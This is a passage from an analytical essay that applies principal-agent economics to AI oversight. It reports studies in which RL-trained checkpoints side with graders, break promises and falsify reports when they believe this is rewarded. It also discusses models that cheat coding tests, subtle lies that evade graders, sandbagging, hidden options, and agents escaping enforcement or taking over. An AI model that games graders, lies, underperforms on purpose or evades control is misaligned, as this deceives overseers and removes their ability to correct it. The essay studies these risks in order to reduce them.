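*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more like that coding model. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is responding to beliefs about reward.

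The researchers set the two authorities against each other because, in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that other authorities must want the same thing, which made it impossible to tell whom a model was trying to please. They trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

They applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

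They then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The checkpoint's honesty in the last column depended on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

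Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues raise the second possibility about any null result from their method. They also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased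 during the training of Claude Fable 5, so the o3 run is probably not an anomaly.

Variety in training may explain some of the difference between models. Suppose training rotates through ten environments, each with its own trick that starts at 1 in 1,000 and grows only when that environment comes up. At the growth rate used above, each trick takes about 380 rounds to reach half of the behaviour in its environment. A general habit of working out what the grader checks, with the same advantage, grows in every round, so it reaches half in 76 rounds even if it starts at 1 in a million.

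*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it was at first. Developers want diverse training because it makes models more capable, so they are unlikely to avoid this pressure by narrowing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper checks the framework on several training pipelines.

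### Building in an aversion to lying

Power over preferences also lets a developer try to raise γ directly, by making lying costly to the model in itself. An employer can look for honest people and encourage a professional culture, but she can't do much about how an employee feels when he lies. A developer can put a model through thousands of situations in which lying would help it and reward it for telling the truth. If the training works, the cost of lying doesn't depend on detection, as a penalty does, so it would also apply after release and on work that nobody can check.

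Hafalir and Menzies (2023), in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model With Lying Costs*, work out what such an aversion is worth to a principal. Their agent chooses whether to work hard, then tells the principal which he did, at a fixed cost to himself if he lies. He is risk averse, and the value he gets from pay is its square root. Suppose hard work costs him 1 and raises the chance of a good result from 25% to 75%. The cheapest pay that makes him work hard and report truthfully is then as follows:

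| Cost of lying | Pay after a good result | Pay after a bad result | Average pay | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 0 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Even a weak aversion to lying helps the principal a good deal. Once the agent dislikes lying as much as the hard work, the principal gets her first-best result by paying a flat wage and believing what the agent tells her. A developer whose rewards are free gains nothing from the savings in pay. But the principal also no longer needs to measure the result, which would be very valuable to someone whose measurements the agent can falsify.

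The aversion also works well with selection. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward is applied to. A model that starts reinforcement learning reluctant to lie will try fewer fakes, leaving less faking to reinforce. Lowering the initial share of fakes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion extends the wait from 38 rounds to 114 under proportional growth, and by far more under the simplest policy-gradient methods. A developer would therefore do best to train honesty first and keep training it alongside the task.

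There is some evidence that trained honesty carries over to new situations. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty under pressure or competing incentives, and found broad improvements. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien replicated the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including gains on subjects outside the training data, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, longer audits and larger models.

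Hafalir and Menzies warn that if the principal doesn't know how averse the agent is to lying, and the agent may be less averse to lying than to the work, a flat wage is never the best way to get hard work, and some agents will lie. A developer who has trained a model to be averse to lying, but doesn't know how strongly, is in this position.

They also warn that paying for results may itself erode honesty, because agents may take it as a sign that nobody trusts them. Suppose the cost of lying starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of difference between what good and bad results are worth to the agent. The principal then has to widen that difference from 1 to 1.25, which lowers the cost of lying to 0.375. Something similar can happen to a model even if it doesn't feel distrusted. If the answers that get the most reward for task performance tend to contain lies, training on them will weaken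 the model's honesty.

### Honesty that only looks right

The reward for honesty also comes from a grader, which has access to the model's report but not to the information available to the model. Suppose 5% of a model's reports contain crude lies, which the grader catches 90% of the time, and another 5% contain subtle lies, which it catches 10% of the time. As before, honest work earns 0.5 and an undetected lie earns 0.6. A detected lie earns nothing. Crude lies then earn 0.06 on average and subtle ones 0.54.

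| Rounds of training | Reports that contain a lie | Reports that the grader flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 21% | 2% |
| 40 | 55% | 5% |

After ten rounds, the developer detects 80% fewer lies, although the model lies slightly more often than before. Confession training also depends on a grader that can recognise a false denial.

In principle, the grader can solve this problem by catching every kind of lie more than one time in six, because a lie then earns less than 0.5 and honesty spreads. The grader doesn't have to be very good on average, but it can't have blind spots. A developer can test for the blind spots she thinks of, but a capable model may find others.

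Even a grader without blind spots can't tell an honest model from one that acts honestly only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Both give the same answers in training and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Højmark and colleagues expect that alignment training may increasingly teach such models what graders want without changing the models' aims. An apparently high γ would then be an ordinary fear of detection, which disappears when the model believes nobody is checking.

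Their experiment suggests a way to tell the two apart. A model with a real aversion to lying should keep its promises at about the same rate whatever it believes about the grader. Between the two beliefs tested, that rate differed by 16 percentage points for the early o3 checkpoint and 78 for the late one. A developer could repeat this measurement before and after honesty training, and credit the training with raising γ only if the model broke fewer promises under both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues warn that the method may stop working if future models notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

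## Principals far less capable than their agents

Economists have long studied principals who know less than their agents, but seldom principals who are much less capable. A dispute over whether this matters began in 2019, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden takeover. In the first part of his scenario, machine learning becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits, and society drifts away from what people want. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence, and people eventually lose control to them.

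The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this did not fit what economists know about delegation. He explained that an agent can earn rents because the principal can't see everything it knows and does, and that she may get less of what she wants even if the agent earns no rents. But these losses are usually modest in economists' models. If she delegates twice as much, she should expect to lose roughly twice as much and still come out ahead. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that people would end up far worse off than if they had never delegated, and he knew of no support for that in the literature.

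Hanson adds that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, so their models already cover very clever ones. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

He claims that smarter agents are no more of a problem "all else equal". But he also lists conditions that make delegation harder, including more hidden information and actions, and agents who can easily coordinate. A more capable AI system can hide more, and copies of one model may coordinate without communicating. A perfectly rational agent in an economic model also chooses only from the options the economist specified, whereas a more capable agent has more options. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, the agent is perfectly rational throughout, yet the joint gain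 falls from 0.40 to 0.05 as faking gets easier.

Since then, AI researchers have also produced results of the kind Hanson could not find. For example, Marklund and colleagues proved that, under the conditions they set, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective causes catastrophe.

### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said that it didn't, and that ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich as a group. People might be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a conflict with AI systems could leave them worse off in absolute terms. Economic models measure an agent's rent but not what the agent does with it. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who might use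 the money she earned to buy a gun and shoot the principal.

Rauba and colleagues use a broader measure, agency loss, which is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. This includes harm that doesn't benefit the agent, but it leaves out what the agent does with its gains after the job.

Carlier and Davidson also considered an AI system that does something catastrophic its designers never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett gave them an example. Suppose a principal rewards a system for cutting carbon dioxide, believing that capturing it is the only way to do so. If a chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, she may be rewarding the system for killing everyone. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so directly. Most models assume that the principal knows every action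 open to the agent, so they cannot be used to show that this kind of accident is unlikely.

Carlier and Davidson report that they searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also warn that results in this field are sensitive to details. In the earlier example of a coding agent that had to patch either a parser or a database, for instance, swapping two of the agent's payoffs left the principal with no bonus that worked.

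They still think new models could help estimate how much AI agents will gain. These gains, or rents, tend to rise as tasks become harder to monitor and fall as agents compete. AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers, which could increase competition, but copies of one model may not compete in the usual sense because they can all learn the same policy in training.

In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's essay, Hanson objected that real employers are also unaware of much of what their agents can do. He argued that if this unawareness caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that every theory simplifies, so one could dismiss any theory because its assumptions may be false. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, saying he had only stated where the burden of argument lay.

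This is a fair reply to a general complaint about assumptions, but it doesn't answer the specific complaint that a result depends on an assumption a more capable agent would break. Six assumptions matter most for the results so far: the principal knows the agent's possible actions, knows its cost of faking, keeps her promises, can enforce her penalties, and observes what the agent does, and there are limits on who can imitate whom.

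### Actions the principal doesn't know about

The assumption that the principal knows every action the agent can take fails first as the capability gap grows. She can't prohibit by name an action she has never thought of.

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, point out that a principal can list the actions she permits instead of those she forbids. The choice makes no difference if she knows every action available to the agent. If she doesn't, a list of forbidden actions leaves her exposed to everything she hasn't thought of. A developer should therefore prefer to list the tools and files that an agent may use. This offers less protection when one item on the list, such as permission to run any program, covers actions the developer can't foresee.

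An agent can also exploit a principal's reliance on such a list by choosing which options to tell her about. Auster and Pavoni show that, under certain conditions, an agent that always prefers a higher action than the principal does will hide moderate options and reveal more extreme ones.

The earlier spending example shows why. There, the agent always prefers to spend 0.3 more than the principal does, and her best cap is 0.7. Suppose she knows only the repair plans that the agent shows her, and it shows her every plan costing up to 0.6 and one costing 0.8. A cap of 0.6 is tight enough that she would do equally well if she also permitted the 0.8 plan, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she resolves such ties in the agent's favour. Compared with the 0.7 cap, the agent's average loss falls from 0.072 to 0.042, while the principal's rises from 0.054 to 0.057.

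They found a similar pattern in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products by their advisers and perceived those products as more extreme.

A principal may also not know what kinds of agent exist. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. Suppose a job is worth 10 to her and she has heard only of suppliers whose cost is 6, so she offers 6. A supplier whose cost is 8 will tell her that such suppliers exist, because otherwise he gets no offer he can accept. A supplier whose cost is 2 will say nothing and keep a surplus of 4. The paper proves that if the buyer is unaware only of more efficient suppliers, no supplier tells her about them. By the same logic, an AI system that gains from its developer's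 low expectations has no reason to tell her that more capable systems are possible.

*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives a more hopeful result for settings with several agents. Each agent reports to a mediator, who tells all the agents about any new possibilities in the reports. The agents then revise their reports, and the process repeats until nobody has anything to add. With suitable transfers, this leads to an efficient outcome given everything the agents collectively know, but it can't account for a possibility that none of them reveals.

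These models barely cover falsification. Auster and Pavoni's agent can hide an action but can't invent one, and their principal doesn't use transfers. Francetich and Schipper's supplier can leave out types but can't make up false ones. *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008) lets either party overlook actions and be surprised after signing the contract. The closest case is a model that Carlier and Davidson describe, in which an employer doesn't realise that a worker can inflate his short-term performance in ways that hurt her later. The worker predictably gains at the employer's expense.

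### A contract for unknown actions

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, shows that when a principal knows some of the agent's actions but not all of them, the contract that guarantees her the most pays him a fixed share of the output. Suppose she pays one third, and knows of an action that would give him an expected 400 after his costs. He will take an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much, so his expected pay is at least 400. She keeps twice what she pays him, so her expected share is at least 800 whichever action he takes.

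Carroll proved that no other single contract gives a better guarantee, even if she fears only one unknown action. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't help either, although he expects that choosing a contract at random would. If the known action produces Y on average and costs the agent c, the best share is √(c/Y), which guarantees her

(√Y − √c)².

With Y = 100 and c = 4, the principal pays the agent 20% and is sure of 64. If she knew that his only alternative was to do nothing, she could keep 96.

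Carroll's principal may know almost nothing about what the agent can do, but she sees the true output. Carroll says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output. Falsification causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent can display an output of 100 without producing anything, at a cost of less than 4. He would do better by faking than by taking the known action, and she would pay him 20 for no output.

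The principal can restore a guarantee if she knows a lower limit on the cost of faking. If each fake unit costs the agent at least 0.1, a 10% share gives him no reason to fake, and Carroll's argument then guarantees her 54. If a fake unit might cost only 0.04, any share low enough to prevent faking would pay him no more than the known action costs him, so she would have no guarantee.

An AI developer who loses nothing by giving rewards can use a steeper reward to protect herself from actions she doesn't know the agent can take. If she gives a reward of β for each unit of true output, the action the agent chooses must produce at least 100 − 4/β units on average, which is 60 when β is 0.1 and 96 when β is 1. But a β of 1 is safe from faking only if each fake unit costs the agent at least 1. If faking costs less than that, she needs a lower β, which guarantees less output.

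### Falsification costs she gets wrong

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that everyone knows γ, the scale of the falsification cost, and their best test depends heavily on it. In the emissions example, a regulator who believes that γ is 1 sets the standard at 1. If γ is really 0.25, even the worst car, at −1, can be made to appear to meet that standard for half of what approval is worth, so every manufacturer cheats and passes. The gains from approving good cars and the losses from approving bad ones cancel out, so the test is worth nothing. A test set for the true γ would be worth about 0.10.

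The table gives the value of the best test for the γ she assumes, given the true γ.

| γ she assumes | True γ = 1 | True γ = 0.5 | True γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.104 |

If she assumes too low a γ, she loses part of the value, but if she assumes one even slightly too high, she can lose all of it. The best test leaves manufacturers indifferent between faking and honesty, so if the true γ is 0.25 and she assumes 0.26, every manufacturer gains slightly by faking its way to the standard.

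The damage is greater when bad approvals are more harmful. If they did ten times as much harm, a regulator who assumed a γ of 1 when it was really 0.25 would lose 2.25 per car tested, nine times what a perfect test could gain her. She might notice that every car was passing when she expected only half to pass, but a developer deciding whether to release a single system has no pass rate to check.

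A developer who tries to measure γ can measure only the cost of the tricks she knows about. The agent may know a less costly one, so her estimate is an upper limit on the true cost, but a rule that keeps the agent honest needs a lower limit. As the agent gets better at finding tricks, the estimate becomes less reliable, and so does everything that depends on knowing γ, including the best slope for a reward, the raised standard and the caps on systems that can fake their ability.

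A model's aversion to lying would help here, because it would apply even to tricks the developer has never heard of, as long as the model recognised them as lies. The developer would still have to establish that the aversion was real.

### Keeping promises and carrying out threats

Commitment depends mainly on the principal, so a gap in capability weakens it less than it weakens the other assumptions. Software can apply the same training reward to a strong model as to a weak one. Promises about release are harder to keep, because a more capable system is more valuable to deploy. In the earlier example where a bad approval did 100 times as much harm as before, the best test rejected 45% of good systems. A company would find it hard to discard a system worth billions because of an unlucky draw, and a capable agent may be good at predicting that the company won't do so.

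Random audits, random approvals and a lower weight on scores that agents can game all depend on the principal committing to them in advance, while screening an agent that can't tell tests from real use doesn't require commitment.

Enforcement is a different problem, since a principal may intend to punish an agent but be unable to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the ideal contract as an enforceable agreement, backed by a court or by people who impose social sanctions or end valuable relationships. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argues that Hanson's case depends entirely on such institutions. His examples are child monarchs whose advisers turned on them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before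 his chief administrator removed him.

Armstrong argues that economists mostly study settings in which institutions punish flagrant betrayal, so the modest losses they find may reflect the institutions more than the agents. His examples show that agents sometimes betray a weak principal completely, but not how often. One reader replied that the useful comparison is with how often advisers deposed adult rulers. Another observed that Hanson asks how dangerous AI agents would be on average, while Christiano asks whether at least one powerful system would turn dangerous. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1% chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

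The audit formula shows what weak enforcement does. If the principal can carry out a penalty only a fraction e of the time, and the agent otherwise keeps its gain, the share of cases she must audit becomes

p ≥ G / (eq(G + F)).

With perfect detection, a gain of 1 from lying and a penalty of 9, the principal has to audit 10% of cases to deter lying if enforcement is certain, and 50% if enforcement works one time in five. If it works less than one time in ten, even auditing every case is not enough, and better detection can't help because audits already catch every lie.

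Carlier and Davidson accept that enforcement could fail if AI systems became much more powerful than human institutions. They find enforcement plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also argue that people would quickly stop using agents they couldn't control. But people may not notice in time that they've lost control, or may keep using such agents because the benefits still seem larger than the losses.

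Repeated dealings can sometimes replace enforcement, because an agent that betrays its principal loses her future business. Suppose an agent gets 1 per period from working for her and values all future periods together at nine times one period. If it would get nothing on its own, it stays loyal unless it gains more than 9 by betraying her. If it could get 0.8 per period on its own, it betrays her for any gain above 1.8. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such arrangements would restrain an AI system powerful enough to defy the police and military, since it would have little to gain from working with people.

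For current systems, enforcement works during training as long as the model can't alter its reward. It is weaker after release and would fail against a system that could prevent people from restricting or replacing it.

### What she sees and whom the agent can imitate

A log can record a strong agent's actions as accurately as a weak one's, provided the agent can't edit it, but the principal is less able to interpret the strong agent's record. A chess novice who writes down every move of a grandmaster's game can't tell whether the grandmaster lost on purpose. A developer may know exactly which lines of code an agent changed without knowing whether they contain a deliberate flaw. Bergemann and colleagues' strongest results require the principal to distinguish the actions that matter, so in practice she may be closer to the case where she measures them only coarsely.

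An AI supervisor could read more of the record than a person could. But Rauba and colleagues point out that AI agents working together also have different information, because each has its own task and context window (the text it can consider at one time).

A strong system can pass as a weak one, and greater capability makes this easier to do convincingly. But a test can prevent a weak system from passing as a strong one by requiring a result the weak system can't produce, such as a proof that a computer can check. This can work even when the principal is far less capable than the system, because she doesn't need to be able to find the proof herself. It fails if the system can steal the answer or tamper with the checker.

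The results on sandbagging depend only on this limit, so the conclusion that permissions shouldn't tighten as measured ability rises still applies where tests are well protected. But no test of ability can stop a misaligned system from imitating an aligned one, because the misaligned system already has every ability it needs to behave well.

A developer who disguises her tests has the opposite problem, because she has to imitate real use. Chen and colleagues' screening result still holds when the agent has some clues about whether a situation is real, but it fails if a sign appears often enough in real use and never in tests. A more capable agent is likely to notice more such signs.

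### When doing outgrows checking

Even a principal who can understand her agent's work may not have time to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. This widens the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

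Suppose checking a piece of work costs 20. If the work itself costs 50, checking makes up 29% of the total. If the cost of the work falls to 1, checking makes up 95%, so a company that skips it can produce 21 times as much for the same money.

Skipping the check can also be profitable for the company but harmful overall. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the company 200 and other people 1,000, the company expects to lose 10 by not checking, which is less than the 20 it saves, but the total expected loss, including the company's, is 60. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality and recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost.

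Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and companies are automating the junior jobs in which they learn. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced workers help to train their own replacements by turning what they know into training data. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent.

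The widening gap follows largely from Catalini and colleagues' assumption that checking remains tied to human time. This is plausible for judging whether a business plan is sound or a safety report is complete, but much less so for work that software can verify, such as a formal proof, where the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of doing the work. They themselves suggest tools that condense an agent's behaviour so that experts can assess it quickly, AI-assisted practice that trains experts faster, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens.

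Their argument also suggests that losses can grow faster than the work delegated, whereas Hanson expects them to grow in proportion to it. Suppose a company can audit 50 tasks a day, its audits always expose a lie, and the agent gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 9 if caught. With 100 tasks a day, the company audits half of them, far more than the 10% it needs to deter lying. With 1,000 tasks a day, it audits only 5%, so a tenfold increase in work has raised the number of tasks on which the agent can expect to gain by lying from none to 1,000.
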